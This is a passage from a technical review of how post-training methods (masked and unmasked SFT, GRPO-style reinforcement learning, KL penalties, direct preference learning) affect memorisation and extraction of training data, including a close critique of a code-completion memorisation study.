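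It is also unclear whether the experiment used a loss mask. Szep and colleagues masked names in the follow-up plans to "prevent direct training on sensitive information", which suggests that they meant to keep the letters out of the loss. Their appendix names the software, SFTTrainer, but not this setting. According to Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer*, the tool's current documentation, it masks prompts by default when a dataset stores prompts and responses separately, but not when each example is a single text or conversation. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* for an earlier version gives the same default for separate prompts. If Szep and colleagues stored each letter and plan as one text and kept the default, the loss covered every name in the letters. The result therefore isn't clear evidence of what leaks through a mask. If the letters were in the loss, the probes recovered notably few names.

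### Copying a secret and recalling it

Planted secrets avoid the problem of guessing because the tester chooses them at random. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, an OpenAI study, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) used them in supervised fine-tuning with masked inputs. In one of their tasks, the model reads a customer's question to a bank and labels what the customer wants. For the planted examples, the response must also include an invented customer name and a random four-digit reference code. The code is always in the response, where the loss covers it. The input either shows the code as well or has "[redacted]" in its place.

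After training, Schwarzschild and colleagues hid the code from the input in both cases and measured its exposure score. If the input had shown the code during training, the median score for a 20-billion-parameter model stayed below 1.2 bits even after 64 repetitions. A model that had never trained on the codes scored 0.98. If the input had hidden the code, the median reached the maximum of 13.29 bits, or first place among all the candidates, by 16 repetitions. They found the same gap in two other tasks, one of which uses screenshots and longer codes:

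| Task | Code visible during training | Code redacted during training | Maximum score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank queries | 1.18 bits after 64 repetitions | 13.29 bits after 16 | 13.29 |
| Questions about financial tables | 0.87 bits after 512 repetitions | 13.29 bits after 32 | 13.29 |
| Typing a code shown in a screenshot | 1.39 bits after 128 repetitions | 14.29 bits after 4 | 14.29 |

When the input shows the code 2893, the model can complete the response by copying it from a few lines earlier. If the code is hidden, the model has to recall it, so it can lower the loss only by storing a link between this customer and 2893 in its weights. Schwarzschild and colleagues tested for copying by putting a different code in the input after training. Models trained with visible codes copied the new code in every case in the bank task and in 91.2% of cases in the screenshot task.

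We would expect this because the gradients on copied tokens are small. Schwarzschild and colleagues add that a model that had not yet learned to copy might memorise even a visible secret.

They also tested encoded secrets, which fall between visible and redacted codes. In one version, the input gave the code as a 14-digit binary number, so the information was present but hard to use. Exposure was generally higher than with visible codes and lower than with redacted ones. After 64 repetitions, two smaller models returned all 64 training codes when given the familiar binary numbers, but none of 256 new codes in the same format. They had apparently memorised particular pairs of binary numbers and codes rather than learning to convert one into the other. When the binary number was removed from the input, the models could not produce any of the codes, so a test without that cue would have missed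 the memorisation.

The result with visible codes is reassuring for masked prompts. The secret appeared in both the masked input and the response, where it counted towards the loss, yet hundreds of repetitions left no measurable recall. A secret that appears only in the masked input should leave even less, since the model doesn't need it to predict the response, although Schwarzschild and colleagues did not test this case. The danger is in responses that add information missing from the prompt, such as a reference number or a fact from a private database, because the loss trains the model to store it.

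The finding also helps to interpret the leakage that Furukawa and Oprea measured. A mathematics problem shares its subject, its method and often its numbers with its solution, so training on the solution can make the problem easier to reconstruct without any verbatim memory of the prompt. A random code has no such connection to the text around it. This suggests that prompt masking protects arbitrary details, such as an account number, better than it protects the content of a question. No experiment has yet compared the two kinds of prompt in one model.

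Planted secrets have their own weakness as a test, because they affect each other. In the bank task, codes that occurred four times had a median exposure of 3.95 bits when every code occurred four times, but 13.29 bits when the other three-quarters of the codes occurred 16, 32 or 64 times. The mixed training set also contained far more planted examples (1,856 against 256), so the cause could be the more frequent codes or the total number of examples. Four repetitions were nearly harmless in one dataset and enough in the other for the model to rank the typical code at or near the top of the candidates, so developers can't assume that a number of repetitions found safe in one experiment is safe elsewhere.

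### Whether later data is memorised more

One argument that post-training data is especially at risk is that it comes last in training. Schwarzschild and colleagues tested the effect of timing within a single fine-tuning run, using redacted codes. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on an email-rewriting task and showed it each code eight times, in either the first or the last fifth of training. Showing the codes late rather than early raised the median exposure from 3.26 to 6.80 bits, which moved the typical code from about 1,040th to 90th among the 10,000 candidates.

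That run kept the learning rate constant. Developers more often lower it over the course of training, commonly along a cosine curve that ends near zero. In the bank task, this reversed the effect:

| Timing of the eight repetitions | Constant learning rate | Cosine decay |
|---|---|---|
| First fifth of training | 3.68 bits | 8.76 bits |
| Middle fifth | 8.74 bits | 8.16 bits |
| Last fifth | 13.29 bits | 1.32 bits |

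Under cosine decay, codes from the last fifth of training were barely easier to guess than codes the model had never trained on. They were the most recent data, but the update steps were by then too small to store them.

The two columns differ in more than the schedule, because the cosine run started at twice the learning rate of the constant run. This may explain why its early codes were memorised so well. The screenshot task offers a cleaner comparison because both schedules had the same peak learning rate and warm-up. Each code occurred only twice. As the second occurrence moved from the middle of training towards the end, exposure rose with a constant rate but fell with cosine decay. Both trends held for four models and every random seed.

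Recency and learning rate therefore have opposing effects on memorisation in many real training runs. Later data has less time to be forgotten, but smaller steps store less of it in the weights. The image-model experiment by Jagielski and colleagues fits this pattern. For a whole pipeline, each stage's learning-rate schedule matters as well as the order of the stages, since an example near the end of a stage with cosine decay may be among the least memorised in it.

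The spacing between repetitions also affects exposure. With cosine decay, two occurrences 125 steps apart led to higher exposure than two occurrences 16 steps apart, even when the second came at the same point in training. Schwarzschild and colleagues suggest that this is because the wider gap puts the first occurrence at a higher learning rate. A count of repetitions leaves out spacing and learning rate, so it is a rough guide to risk even when two methods show each example equally often.

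### Why some recipes keep the loss on prompts

If masking lowers extraction, that is a reason to mask every prompt. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends doing so because loss on prompts "wastes gradient signal" and can make the model memorise prompts instead of learning to respond to them. Some researchers still train on the prompts as well, because this may produce a better model.

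In 2024, Shi and colleagues argued for training on instructions as well as responses. Chatterjee and colleagues reported that this helped only on datasets with long prompts and short responses, or with few examples. Huerta-Enochian and Ko likewise found that giving prompts a small weight in the loss helped when responses were short and made little difference when they were long. When responses are short or examples are few, the responses alone give the model little to learn from.

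Chatterjee and colleagues then ran a much larger search. They gave prompts and responses separate weights of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1, which makes 35 usable settings, and trained five models on three datasets with each setting. The usual setting, with prompts at 0 and responses at 1, did not have the best average score over five benchmarks in any of the 15 combinations of model and dataset. Weighting both at 1 was best in one combination. The best setting beat the usual one by an average of 6.55% in relative terms, with gains from 0.45% to 20.25%.

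These figures are weaker evidence against masking than they appear. With 35 settings to choose from, one that was just as good as the rest would still come first in none of the 15 combinations about 65% of the time. The average gain is also calculated for the best setting, chosen after the benchmark scores were known, so it could not have been negative. When Chatterjee and colleagues counted each benchmark separately, the best prompt weight was above zero in 43 of 75 cases, and they conclude that ignoring prompts is suboptimal. But the best weight was zero in the other 32 cases, compared with about 11 expected by chance if all settings were equally good, since only 5 of the 35 had a prompt weight of zero. Their data is better evidence that the ideal weight varies from case to case than that masking generally hurts.

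A comparison in African languages gives a smaller but simpler result. In *Improving Multilingual Math Reasoning for African Languages*, Ogundepo, Oladipo and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B on 30,000 synthetic school mathematics problems in nine languages, with and without the loss on prompts. They summed the loss over tokens instead of averaging it, so masking did not increase the weight of each response token. They then tested the model on problems in five of the training languages and in English and French.

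| Test language | Loss on prompts and responses | Loss on responses only |
|---|---|---|
| Yoruba | 25.6% | 19.6% |
| Igbo | 22.0% | 23.6% |
| Hausa | 32.4% | 32.8% |
| Swahili | 54.4% | 50.8% |
| Zulu | 24.0% | 21.6% |
| English | 65.6% | 69.2% |
| French | 51.6% | 53.2% |
| Average | 39.4% | 38.7% |
| Average without English and French | 31.8% | 29.7% |

Ogundepo and colleagues suggest that computing the loss on prompts gives the model extra practice in languages it has rarely encountered. This is plausible, since a prompt in Yoruba is also a sample of Yoruba text, and masking did better in English and French. But masking also did slightly better in Igbo and Hausa, and most of the advantage of unmasked training comes from Yoruba. With 250 test questions per language, the difference of 0.7 points in the overall average amounts to about 12 questions out of 1,750, which a second training run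 could easily change.

When a developer has plenty of data with long responses, there is little evidence that masking prompts reduces quality much, and Furukawa and Oprea's rates are a reason to mask them. The choice is harder with short responses or a rare language, where the prompts may be a large part of what the model can learn from.

### Defaults in training libraries

Many developers never explicitly choose whether to mask prompts and instead use their software's default. In version 1.12 of TRL, the Hugging Face library that contains SFTTrainer, the default depends on the data format, so the same conversation can be masked or unmasked depending on how it was saved. If each example has separate fields for the prompt and the completion, the loss covers only the completion. If each example is a list of chat messages, the loss also covers the user's messages unless the developer turns on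 `assistant_only_loss`.

This confuses users. In *Automatic -100 masking of the questions in Labels*, a thread on Hugging Face's forum, a reply explains that the completion-only option alone does not mask the system and user messages in chat-format data. (The label −100 tells the software to ignore a token.) In another thread, *MedGemma finetuning*, a user asks why an example notebook for Google's medical model masks only the image tokens and trains on the prompt and the answer. A reply says the notebook follows SFTTrainer's default. A hospital that adapted such a notebook to its own text records could train on the full prompts without deciding to.

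Other libraries make the setting more visible. Version 0.4 of torchtune, a fine-tuning library from PyTorch, has a `train_on_input` option for data with separate inputs and outputs, and it is off by default. Axolotl, another open fine-tuning tool, has a similar option, and the example in OpenAccess AI Collective's *Template-free prompt construction* turns it off to mask parts of the data. Calling a model "instruction-tuned" therefore does not establish that its prompts were masked. An outsider would need the training configuration and the dataset format to check.

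## What a reinforcement learning update can carry into the weights

In supervised fine-tuning, the developer or the software's default determines whether the loss covers the prompt. In reinforcement learning, the loss covers only text that the model writes, so there is no such setting. The prompt, the reference solution and the known answer can still affect the update, but in different ways and to different extents.

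GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) is a common method for RLVR. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on a mathematics model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced it as a variant of PPO (proximal policy optimisation) that needs fewer computing resources. PPO trains a second network to predict the expected score, whereas GRPO uses the average score of several attempts at the same problem. Developers therefore often run GRPO with many more samples per prompt, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

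### One step of GRPO

For each prompt Q in a batch, the step has four parts:

1. The model samples a group of G rollouts. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 per question, and *DAPO* (2025), an open training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, used 16.
2. A checker or reward model scores each rollout, for example with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.
3. The software subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the advantage Aᵢ of rollout i.
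4. The weights move a small step in the direction

(1/G) Σᵢ (1/Lᵢ) Σₜ Aᵢ ∇ log P(yᵢₜ | Q, yᵢ₁ … yᵢ,ₜ₋₁)

where yᵢₜ is token t of rollout i, Lᵢ is the rollout's length and ∇ stands for the gradient. This leaves out the KL penalty and assumes one update per batch of rollouts.

Suppose the model writes eight rollouts and two are correct. The average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct rollout has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = +1.73 and each wrong one has −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage, including any wrong steps in a solution that ends correctly. If only one rollout were correct, the advantages would be +2.65 and −0.38, so rarer successes are reinforced more strongly.

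If all eight rollouts are correct, or all eight are wrong, each score equals the average and every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from the prompt in that step. *DAPO* discards such groups and samples more prompts until the batch is full. Its training curves show the share of fully solved prompts rising over time. A prompt can therefore stay in the dataset for many passes but contribute to only a few updates.

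SFT has no such cut-off. *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (2026) points out that SFT gives an example the model has mastered the same coefficient as one it cannot solve. The gradient of log P still shrinks as the model becomes certain of the reference wording, which softens the contrast with GRPO. But GRPO's gradient fades when the answers are right, whatever the wording. If a model already solves a problem reliably in its own way, SFT still pushes it towards the reference solution's exact words, which can add memorisation without adding much skill.

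### How the group average affects the prompt

The inner sum in the GRPO formula runs over rollout tokens only, and the prompt Q appears after the vertical bar as context. Masked SFT has the same structure, with the reference response in place of the rollouts and a weight of 1 in place of the advantage. Both methods leave prompt tokens out of the loss, so masking cannot explain why one would memorise more than the other.

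The advantages could create a difference, though. Training on a response changes the prompt's probability according to the inner product of their gradients. If gᵢ is the gradient of the log-probability of rollout i, g_Q that of the prompt and η the learning rate, a GRPO step gives

change in log P(Q) ≈ (η/G) Σᵢ Aᵢ (gᵢ · g_Q)

when the rollouts are equally long. The advantages in a group always add up to zero, so any effect on the prompt that all the rollouts share cancels out. For example, if every rollout about a polynomial has an inner product of 1 with the prompt, the sum is zero. If the two correct rollouts have 1.2 and the six wrong ones have 1.0, the change is 0.087η. Masked SFT on a single solution with an inner product of 1.2 would change log P(Q) by 1.2η, about 14 times as much at the same learning rate.

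This is a reason, independent of the mask, to expect less accidental leakage per step from GRPO than from masked SFT. The prediction is based on algebra rather than measurement. The cancellation also applies when SFT would make a prompt less probable, so GRPO would tend to leave that prompt's probability closer to where it was.

When a rollout restates the problem, the prompt's words count towards the loss. Suppose both correct rollouts and two of the six wrong ones copy out the question. The copied words have a total weight of 2 × 1.73 − 2 × 0.58 = 2.31, so the step makes copying them more likely. If all eight rollouts copy the question, the weights cancel, provided that every token counts equally, as in *DAPO*. The original GRPO divides each rollout's loss by its length, so if correct rollouts are half as long as wrong ones, half of the positive weight remains. The effect is probably weak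 either way, since Schwarzschild and colleagues found almost no recall of secrets that the model could copy from its input.

### Reweighting text the model already writes

SFT and reinforcement learning differ more clearly in the responses they train on. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) simplifies GRPO by using a yes-or-no reward and removing group normalisation, and finds that the gradient then has the same form as in SFT. The remaining difference is that SFT fits responses from a fixed dataset, while the simplified GRPO fits the model's own successful rollouts.

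A model almost never produces an unfamiliar reference solution word for word by chance. Suppose the model's average loss on a 500-token solution is 0.5 nats (about 0.72 bits) per token. The text is quite predictable, since the model gives a typical token a probability of about 61%, yet the chance of sampling the whole solution exactly is e⁻²⁵⁰, or less than one in 10¹⁰⁸. Reinforcement learning can reward other correct solutions to the problem, but it has no realistic way to train on that exact text.

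Reinforcement learning can, however, strengthen a model's recall of text it learned at an earlier stage. *DeepSeekMath* took its roughly 144,000 reinforcement learning questions from the data it had already used for SFT. Suppose that after SFT a model could recite a question's reference solution in one rollout out of eight. The checker would mark that rollout correct, and GRPO would make the recitation more likely, although the reinforcement learning stage never supplied the text. A tester who then recovered the solution could not tell from the recovery alone which stage was responsible.

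The results in *DeepSeekMath* are consistent with this reweighting. After reinforcement learning, the most common of several sampled answers was right more often, but the chance that at least one of them was right did not improve. The model became more reliable mainly on problems it could already sometimes solve. *DeepSeekMath* suggests that this may be partly because the training used familiar questions and a simple sampling method, so other recipes could teach the model more.

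In *From Representation to Readout*, Dai, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied membership inference attacks that use reinforcement learning to make a model reconstruct candidate texts. They measured how much a simple classifier could learn about the next token from the model's hidden states, and how much of that information the model's own output layer used. SFT changed both quantities more for training texts than for other texts. With the reinforcement learning attacks, the two groups differed mainly in how much of the information the output layer used, which fell overall but fell less for training texts. This suggests that reinforcement learning can change how readily a model expresses what it has stored about a text without making it store much more.

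### How many bits a score can carry

In Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), John Schulman argues that reinforcement learning also gives the model far less information to store. Every token of a supervised example provides information, but in reinforcement learning the model generates the tokens itself, so only the score gives it new information about the task.

More formally, the update from one rollout is the advantage A times S, the gradient of the rollout's log-probability. Call the unknown scoring rule R. Given the model and its training history, S does not depend on R, so

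information about R in the update ≤ H(A)

where H(A) is the entropy of the advantage, the average number of bits needed to record it. With a yes-or-no score, this is at most about 1 bit per rollout, however long the rollout is.

When a model succeeds 25% of the time, the result of one rollout has an entropy of 0.81 bits, so eight results carry at most 6.5 bits. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula, multiplying the number of rollouts by the entropy of the reward. The 500-token reference solution carries 250 nats, or about 361 bits, which is 56 times as much. At the typical loss estimated by Thinking Machines Lab, 0.69 nats per token, it would carry 500 bits. A model would need the full 361 or 500 bits to memorise the solution perfectly, but far fewer to learn the method and apply it elsewhere.

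Even 6.5 bits is an overestimate, because rollouts with the same final answer always get the same score. If the eight rollouts contain five different answers, either one of the five is right or none is. The scores then have only six possible outcomes, so they carry at most 2.6 bits.

Even a large reinforcement learning run carries little information in total. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model, trained on about 5.3 million rollouts. If each rollout carries at most 1 bit, the run carried at most about 5.3 million bits. At 1 bit per token, about 10,600 supervised solutions of 500 tokens each would carry as much.

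### Tests of the argument

If reinforcement learning passes on so little information, it should work even when very few parameters can be trained. Thinking Machines Lab tested this with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. The smallest version for Llama 3.1 8B has about 3 million trainable parameters. On mathematics problems, reinforcement learning with the smallest LoRA worked as well as reinforcement learning on all the weights. Under SFT, small versions fell behind once the training data exceeded their capacity.

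Morris and colleagues went much further, training as few as 13 parameters of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on GSM8K, a set of 7,500 school mathematics problems:

| Trained parameters | Accuracy after SFT | Accuracy after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 83% | 91% |
| 120 | 84% | 95% |

Thirteen parameters occupy 26 bytes, or 208 bits. That is too little to store even one 361-bit solution, and amounts to less than 0.03 bits per training problem. Memorising GSM8K problems therefore cannot account for most of the gain from reinforcement learning, or for the smaller gain from SFT at this size.

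The 15-point gain may overstate what the model learned about mathematics. Morris and colleagues also cite another study in which the same untrained model scored 88.2% on GSM8K, so part of the improvement could come from adapting to the test's answer format. They mention that Qwen models may already have trained on similar problems. Although a small update can be enough, ordinary reinforcement learning changes billions of weights, which leaves ample room for details that the task doesn't require. Neither experiment measured how much text those weights retained.

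*Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL*, a blog post, tests memorisation directly, but in a very small network that has to learn one random number. With the right answer as a training target, the network learned it in two attempts, however many numbers were possible. Reinforcement learning, with only "right" or "wrong" as feedback, also memorised the number, but needed 19 attempts for 10 possible numbers, 129 for 100 and 599 for 500. A guess with a 1% chance of success carries about 0.08 bits, so 129 guesses carry about 10 bits, which roughly agrees with the 6.6 bits needed to pick out one number in 100. A version with language models was inconclusive because only 3 of 120 runs converged.

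By this bit count, reinforcement learning provides little information, yet it improves models quickly. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), an openly speculative essay, accepts the count and explains the speed by arguing that the few bits all concern success at the task. Most of the bits in SFT go to predicting words that make no difference to whether the answer is right. Morris and colleagues make the same point when they describe SFT as storing useful structure together with irrelevant details. These details matter most to someone trying to extract training data, because they distinguish a copy of the training text from a competent answer to the same question.

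### What the bound leaves out

The bound limits only what an update reveals about the scoring rule, which in RLVR depends on the known answer. The derivation takes S as given, but the prompt shapes every rollout and every term of S, so the bound does not limit what the update reveals about the prompt. Changing a name in a word problem would change the rollouts and the whole gradient, even if the scores stayed the same. The 6.5-bit bound therefore does not guarantee that the prompt's wording stays out of the weights. In *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) were able to detect prompts used in RLVR from changes in the model's behaviour on them.

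The bound also doesn't cover the wording of the rollouts. Each rollout contains hundreds or thousands of tokens that the model sampled partly at random, and training raises or lowers the probability of that particular text. Morris and colleagues expect the effects of this random wording to cancel out as the model samples new rollouts. This seems plausible when the rollouts vary a lot, but if the model keeps writing nearly the same successful solution, the updates would reinforce its wording.

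The known answer is easier to memorise than the bit count might suggest, because it is short and the bits add up over repeated passes. *DAPO* rewrote about 17,000 mathematics problems so that each has an integer as its answer. An integer from 0 to 999 takes about 10 bits, so if every pass carried 2.6 bits about it, four passes would be enough in principle. Each pass carries less information as the model improves. At a 99% success rate, eight results carry at most 0.65 bits. If the model cannot find the answer, the update carries no information about it, because every advantage is zero.

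When a checker compares only final answers, more passes do not help the model learn the wording of a reference solution, because the checker's scores contain no information about that wording beyond what the answer implies. Consistent with this, Dai and colleagues also found that when the reward in RLVR did not depend on the reference solution, the model's behaviour on training problems changed, but membership signals based on likelihood did not rise correspondingly.

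A reward that measured similarity to the reference text in steps of 1% could pass on much more. With 101 possible values, each rollout could carry up to 6.7 bits and a group of eight up to 53 bits, and those bits would be about the text itself. A model could then approach the reference wording through a series of partial matches, without first having to sample all of it by luck, so knowing only that such a recipe used reinforcement learning would be little help in judging its risk.

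*DeepSeekMath* also tried scoring each reasoning step separately, which raises the limit by giving several scores per rollout. Thinking Machines Lab restricts its claim of about 1 bit per rollout to policy gradient methods with a single reward at the end. But more feedback slowed learning in the blog post's random-number test. When rewarded for getting closer to the target, the network needed 7,004 attempts to learn with 10 possible numbers and failed to learn within 10,000 attempts with 100 or more.

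### The KL penalty as a second brake

The KL penalty limits how far training can raise the probability of any text above its starting value. In GRPO, it changes the weight of each rollout token from Aᵢ to

Aᵢ + β (P_ref / P − 1)

where P is the token's current probability, P_ref is its probability under a reference copy of the model, usually the starting point, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

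*DeepSeekMath* sets β to 0.04, which makes the penalty weak on any single token. If training has raised a token's probability from 0.2 to 0.8, the penalty adds 0.04 × (0.25 − 1) = −0.03 to the token's weight, and this term can never fall below −0.04. An advantage of +1.73 easily outweighs it. But the penalty does not cancel across a group as the advantages do. If all eight rollouts open with the same phrase, and training has made that phrase more likely than it was at the start, the advantages have no net effect on the phrase while the penalty keeps lowering its probability. The penalty also continues to act when all the rollouts are correct. It should therefore undo incidental changes more effectively than changes that still earn reward.

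RLHF with PPO usually subtracts the penalty from the reward instead, at β log(P/P_ref) for each token. This discourages memorising long texts. If a model went from almost never writing the 500-token solution to reciting it with near certainty, the solution's log-probability would rise by about 250 nats. At a β of 0.04, the penalty would reduce the reward for each recitation by 10 points, while a correct answer would add 1 point under a yes-or-no score. Pappu and colleagues varied the strength of this penalty in their study of code completion.

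The penalty does not provide the same protection against text that the model memorised during SFT. The reference copy is usually the SFT model, so a memorised response is probable under both copies, and repeating it adds almost nothing to the penalty. The penalty may even help to preserve what SFT stored, because it keeps the model near its starting point.

Many RLVR recipes drop the penalty. *DAPO* does so on the grounds that a model learning to write long chains of reasoning has to move far from its starting point anyway. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) omits it too, as do Morris and colleagues on GSM8K. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) warns that the model may then drift so far that its outputs become incoherent. The main consequence for memorisation is that, without the penalty, a solved prompt's gradient is exactly zero, so whatever earlier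 steps stored stays in the weights until training on other prompts overwrites it.

These recipes generally keep clipping, which stops an update from pushing a token further once its probability has changed by a set ratio since the model sampled the rollouts. With the common limit of 20%, a token with probability 0.01 can rise to about 0.012 before the next batch of rollouts. Repeating this 25 times would take it above 0.9, and 19 times would be enough with *DAPO*'s higher limit of 28%. Clipping therefore slows memorisation but doesn't limit the total change. It has no effect if the developer makes only one update per batch of rollouts, as *DeepSeekMath* did.

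### Which text each method trains on

A method's name does not always indicate where its training text comes from. Rejection sampling fine-tuning, which *DeepSeekMath* compares with GRPO, uses the SFT loss but trains the model on its own sampled solutions, after the developer discards the incorrect ones. In direct preference learning, the preferred and rejected responses may come from people, other models or, as in *DeepSeekMath*, the model itself.

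Direct preference learning and reward-model training can use the same human choices between pairs of responses, and each choice carries at most 1 bit. But only direct preference learning trains a model on the wording of the responses.

On-policy distillation combines features of reinforcement learning and SFT. A student model writes rollouts, and a teacher model gives a probability for every token. The student therefore receives much more information per rollout than in RLVR, which gives a single score at the end. If the teacher has memorised some text, its probabilities could steer the student towards that text, though only from points that the student's own rollouts reach.

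| Method | Text in the loss | Data that acts only through scores | Text the model only reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT without a mask | Prompt and reference response | None | None |
| SFT with masked prompts | Reference response | None | Prompt |
| Direct preference learning | Preferred and rejected responses | None | Prompt |
| Reward-model training | None; the loss fits the human choice | None | Prompt and both responses |
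| RLHF, final stage | The model's own rollouts | Preference data, through the reward model | Prompt |
| RLVR | The model's own rollouts | Known answer, through the checker | Prompt |
| On-policy distillation | The student's own rollouts | Teacher's training data, through its token probabilities | Prompt |

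## The code-completion study behind the claim

If a score carries only a few bits, reinforcement learning should pass on very little of the data behind the scores. Pappu and colleagues tested this on code-completion models, and Barbero and colleagues cite their study for the claim about equal compute. Ilia Shumailov and Jamie Hayes worked on both papers. In their first version, from June 2024, Pappu and colleagues left direct preference learning and larger models as open questions. They added experiments on both for the final version, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2025.

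### How the test works

In code completion, the prompt is a program with a piece missing from the middle, and the response is the missing piece. Pappu and colleagues had Gemini Ultra, a large Google model, write 6,554 Python programs for cryptographic tasks such as encrypting a message or checking a signature. The programs use an invented library called `legitimate_crypto`, so that no model could have learned its commands in pretraining.

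In 3,562 of the programs, called "full examples", the missing piece is a random line of code. The other 2,992 programs open a file. In 1,489 of these, Pappu and colleagues replaced the file path with one of 100 invented paths containing a person's name, such as `/MyDownloads/MedicalRecords/ChristopherGarcia`. The invented paths stand in for personal information, and each occurs in about 15 programs.

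The language model is Gemini Nano-1, which has 1.8 billion parameters and was further pretrained on 14 billion tokens of public code. The reward model has 220 million parameters. It learned to give high scores to the full examples and the planted paths, and low scores to the 1,503 programs with ordinary paths. Most of the models were also trained on public Python programs to keep their general coding ability.

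To test for memorisation, Pappu and colleagues gave a model the prompt, decoded up to 64 tokens greedily and applied their counterfactual test with its 0.1 cut-off, using a control model trained only on public code. They excluded missing pieces that were shorter than 10 tokens or closely resembled something in the prompt, because a model could guess or copy them.

They also compared the missing piece with every stretch of output of equal length. Models tend to write more after reinforcement learning, and the extra text can hide a match, so without this step the comparison would have favoured reinforcement learning. In one of their examples, the output starts with exactly the right line and then continues with several others. The ordinary edit distance is 0.82, but the distance to the closest stretch is 0.

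### The headline comparison

The main comparison uses the same test programs in two ways. One model trained on them directly with SFT. The other went through reinforcement learning with their prompts, using a reward model that had already trained on the programs. This second model started from a checkpoint that had never trained on the test programs, so any recall had to come from the reinforcement learning stage.

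The SFT model memorised 17.6% of the full examples, or about 630 lines, while the reinforcement learning model memorised 0.9%, or about 30. The SFT model reproduced the planted paths in 50% of cases and the reinforcement learning model in none. Guessing at random among the 100 paths would be right about 1% of the time, so the SFT model had learned many of the individual pairings of program and path.

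Even the 0.9% may overstate what came through the reward model. The count includes lines that the trained model gets right and the control gets wrong, but doesn't subtract lines where the reverse is true. Any two models that write code slightly differently will disagree on some lines, so the count would probably be above zero even if nothing had leaked. A second control model would have shown how much of the 0.9% is noise.

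The reward model had learned its training data. It scored the planted paths clearly higher than the ordinary ones, whereas a reward model that had not trained on these programs scored the two groups almost alike. This information could have leaked to the language model, but a language model that has never been trained on text with `ChristopherGarcia` in this position is very unlikely to generate it and receive the high score.

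Pappu and colleagues then weakened the KL penalty to see whether it was limiting memorisation. At a strength of 0.005, the model ended up answering every prompt with `#`, the symbol that opens a Python comment. Comments make up 40–50% of the lines in the full examples, all of which had positive labels, so the reward model had probably learned to favour comments. The language model had picked up this crude regularity in the reward model's training data without memorising any individual example.

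A model that always writes `#` cannot reveal any memorised lines, so this run could not settle the question. A repeat of the experiment used a reward model trained only on the programs with file paths. After 177 passes over the prompts with the same weak penalty, there was still no clear case of memorisation. The resulting model had not collapsed, as it filled in 65.5% of the missing lines correctly on the HumanEval Infilling benchmark. The repeat is probably the study's strongest evidence that the wording of preference data rarely passes through a reward model into the model it is used to train.

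### Recall of prompts

The language model does receive the prompts as input, so whether it memorises them is a separate question. Pappu and colleagues gave the trained model 50 tokens of a prompt and checked whether it produced the next 50. With the weakest KL penalty, it had memorised fewer than 0.5% of the prompts after 70 passes. Stronger penalties gave lower rates. In a shorter run of 14 passes, a tenfold increase in the learning rate nearly doubled the share of prompts memorised, but it stayed below 0.5%.

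These rates are low for so many repetitions, but the study has no SFT run to compare them with. The 17.6% measures recall of missing lines that SFT trained the model to produce, whereas the prompt test measures recall of text that reinforcement learning leaves out of the loss. A fair comparison would train one model with masked SFT and another with reinforcement learning on the same prompts, then test both for recall of those prompts.

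Pappu and colleagues also do not say whether they masked prompts during the SFT stage, which they describe as "self-supervised learning". Furukawa and Oprea's masked SFT models produced near-verbatim matches for only about 1% of their training problems. Their test was too different for us to rank the methods by comparing the two figures, but low recall of prompts is evidently not unique to reinforcement learning.

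### Direct preference learning

The later versions add IPO (identity preference optimisation), a form of direct preference learning. Pappu and colleagues applied it to Google's Gemma models with 2 billion and 7 billion parameters, using the untuned models as controls. The smaller model memorised 18.2% of the full examples and the larger one 19.5%. These rates are close to the 17.6% for SFT and about 20 times the 0.9% for RLHF. This is consistent with IPO's loss, which includes the text of the preferred response.

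On the planted paths, however, both IPO-trained Gemma models memorised only 0.6%, compared with 0% for RLHF and 50% for SFT. Pappu and colleagues conclude that RLHF is the safer choice for sensitive preference data, but there is almost no difference between RLHF and IPO on these paths, which are the part of the dataset that imitates personal information. The researchers do not explain why IPO behaved like SFT on full examples but not on paths.

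The comparison between IPO and RLHF changes the model as well as the method. Gemma and Gemini Nano-1 were pretrained differently, and the study contains no RLHF or SFT run on Gemma. Its table of training settings covers the SFT and reinforcement learning models but not the IPO ones. IPO needs a rejected response for each preferred one, and Pappu and colleagues do not describe the rejected responses they used for the full examples, which all had positive labels. The gap between 0.9% and 18.2% is too large to dismiss, but the study cannot show how much of it is due to IPO.

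### What survives from the SFT stage

A model may retain what it memorised during SFT even after RLHF. To test this, Pappu and colleagues trained a model on the test programs with SFT, then applied reinforcement learning using other programs and a reward model that had not been trained on the test programs. The model had memorised 319 full examples after SFT, and it retained between 43% and 47% of them after reinforcement learning across the three KL strengths they used.

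One of the memorised lines that survived contains the number 23293746182. The number is not in the prompt and would be practically impossible to guess, so the model must have retained it from SFT through reinforcement learning.

In the abstract, Pappu and colleagues state that memorised examples remain memorised "in the majority of cases". For full examples, the result was slightly under half. For the planted paths, it depended on the KL penalty:

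| Stage | KL strength | Planted paths reproduced | Missing lines correct on benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | None | 54.8% | 50.7% |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.5 | 54.8% | 51.9% |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.1 | 46.8% | 43.1% |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.005 | 12.6% | 21.7% |

The model kept all of its recall of the paths it had memorised during SFT when the KL penalty was strong, but lost more than three-quarters of it when the penalty was weak. Weakening the penalty also slightly increased memorisation of the reinforcement learning prompts.

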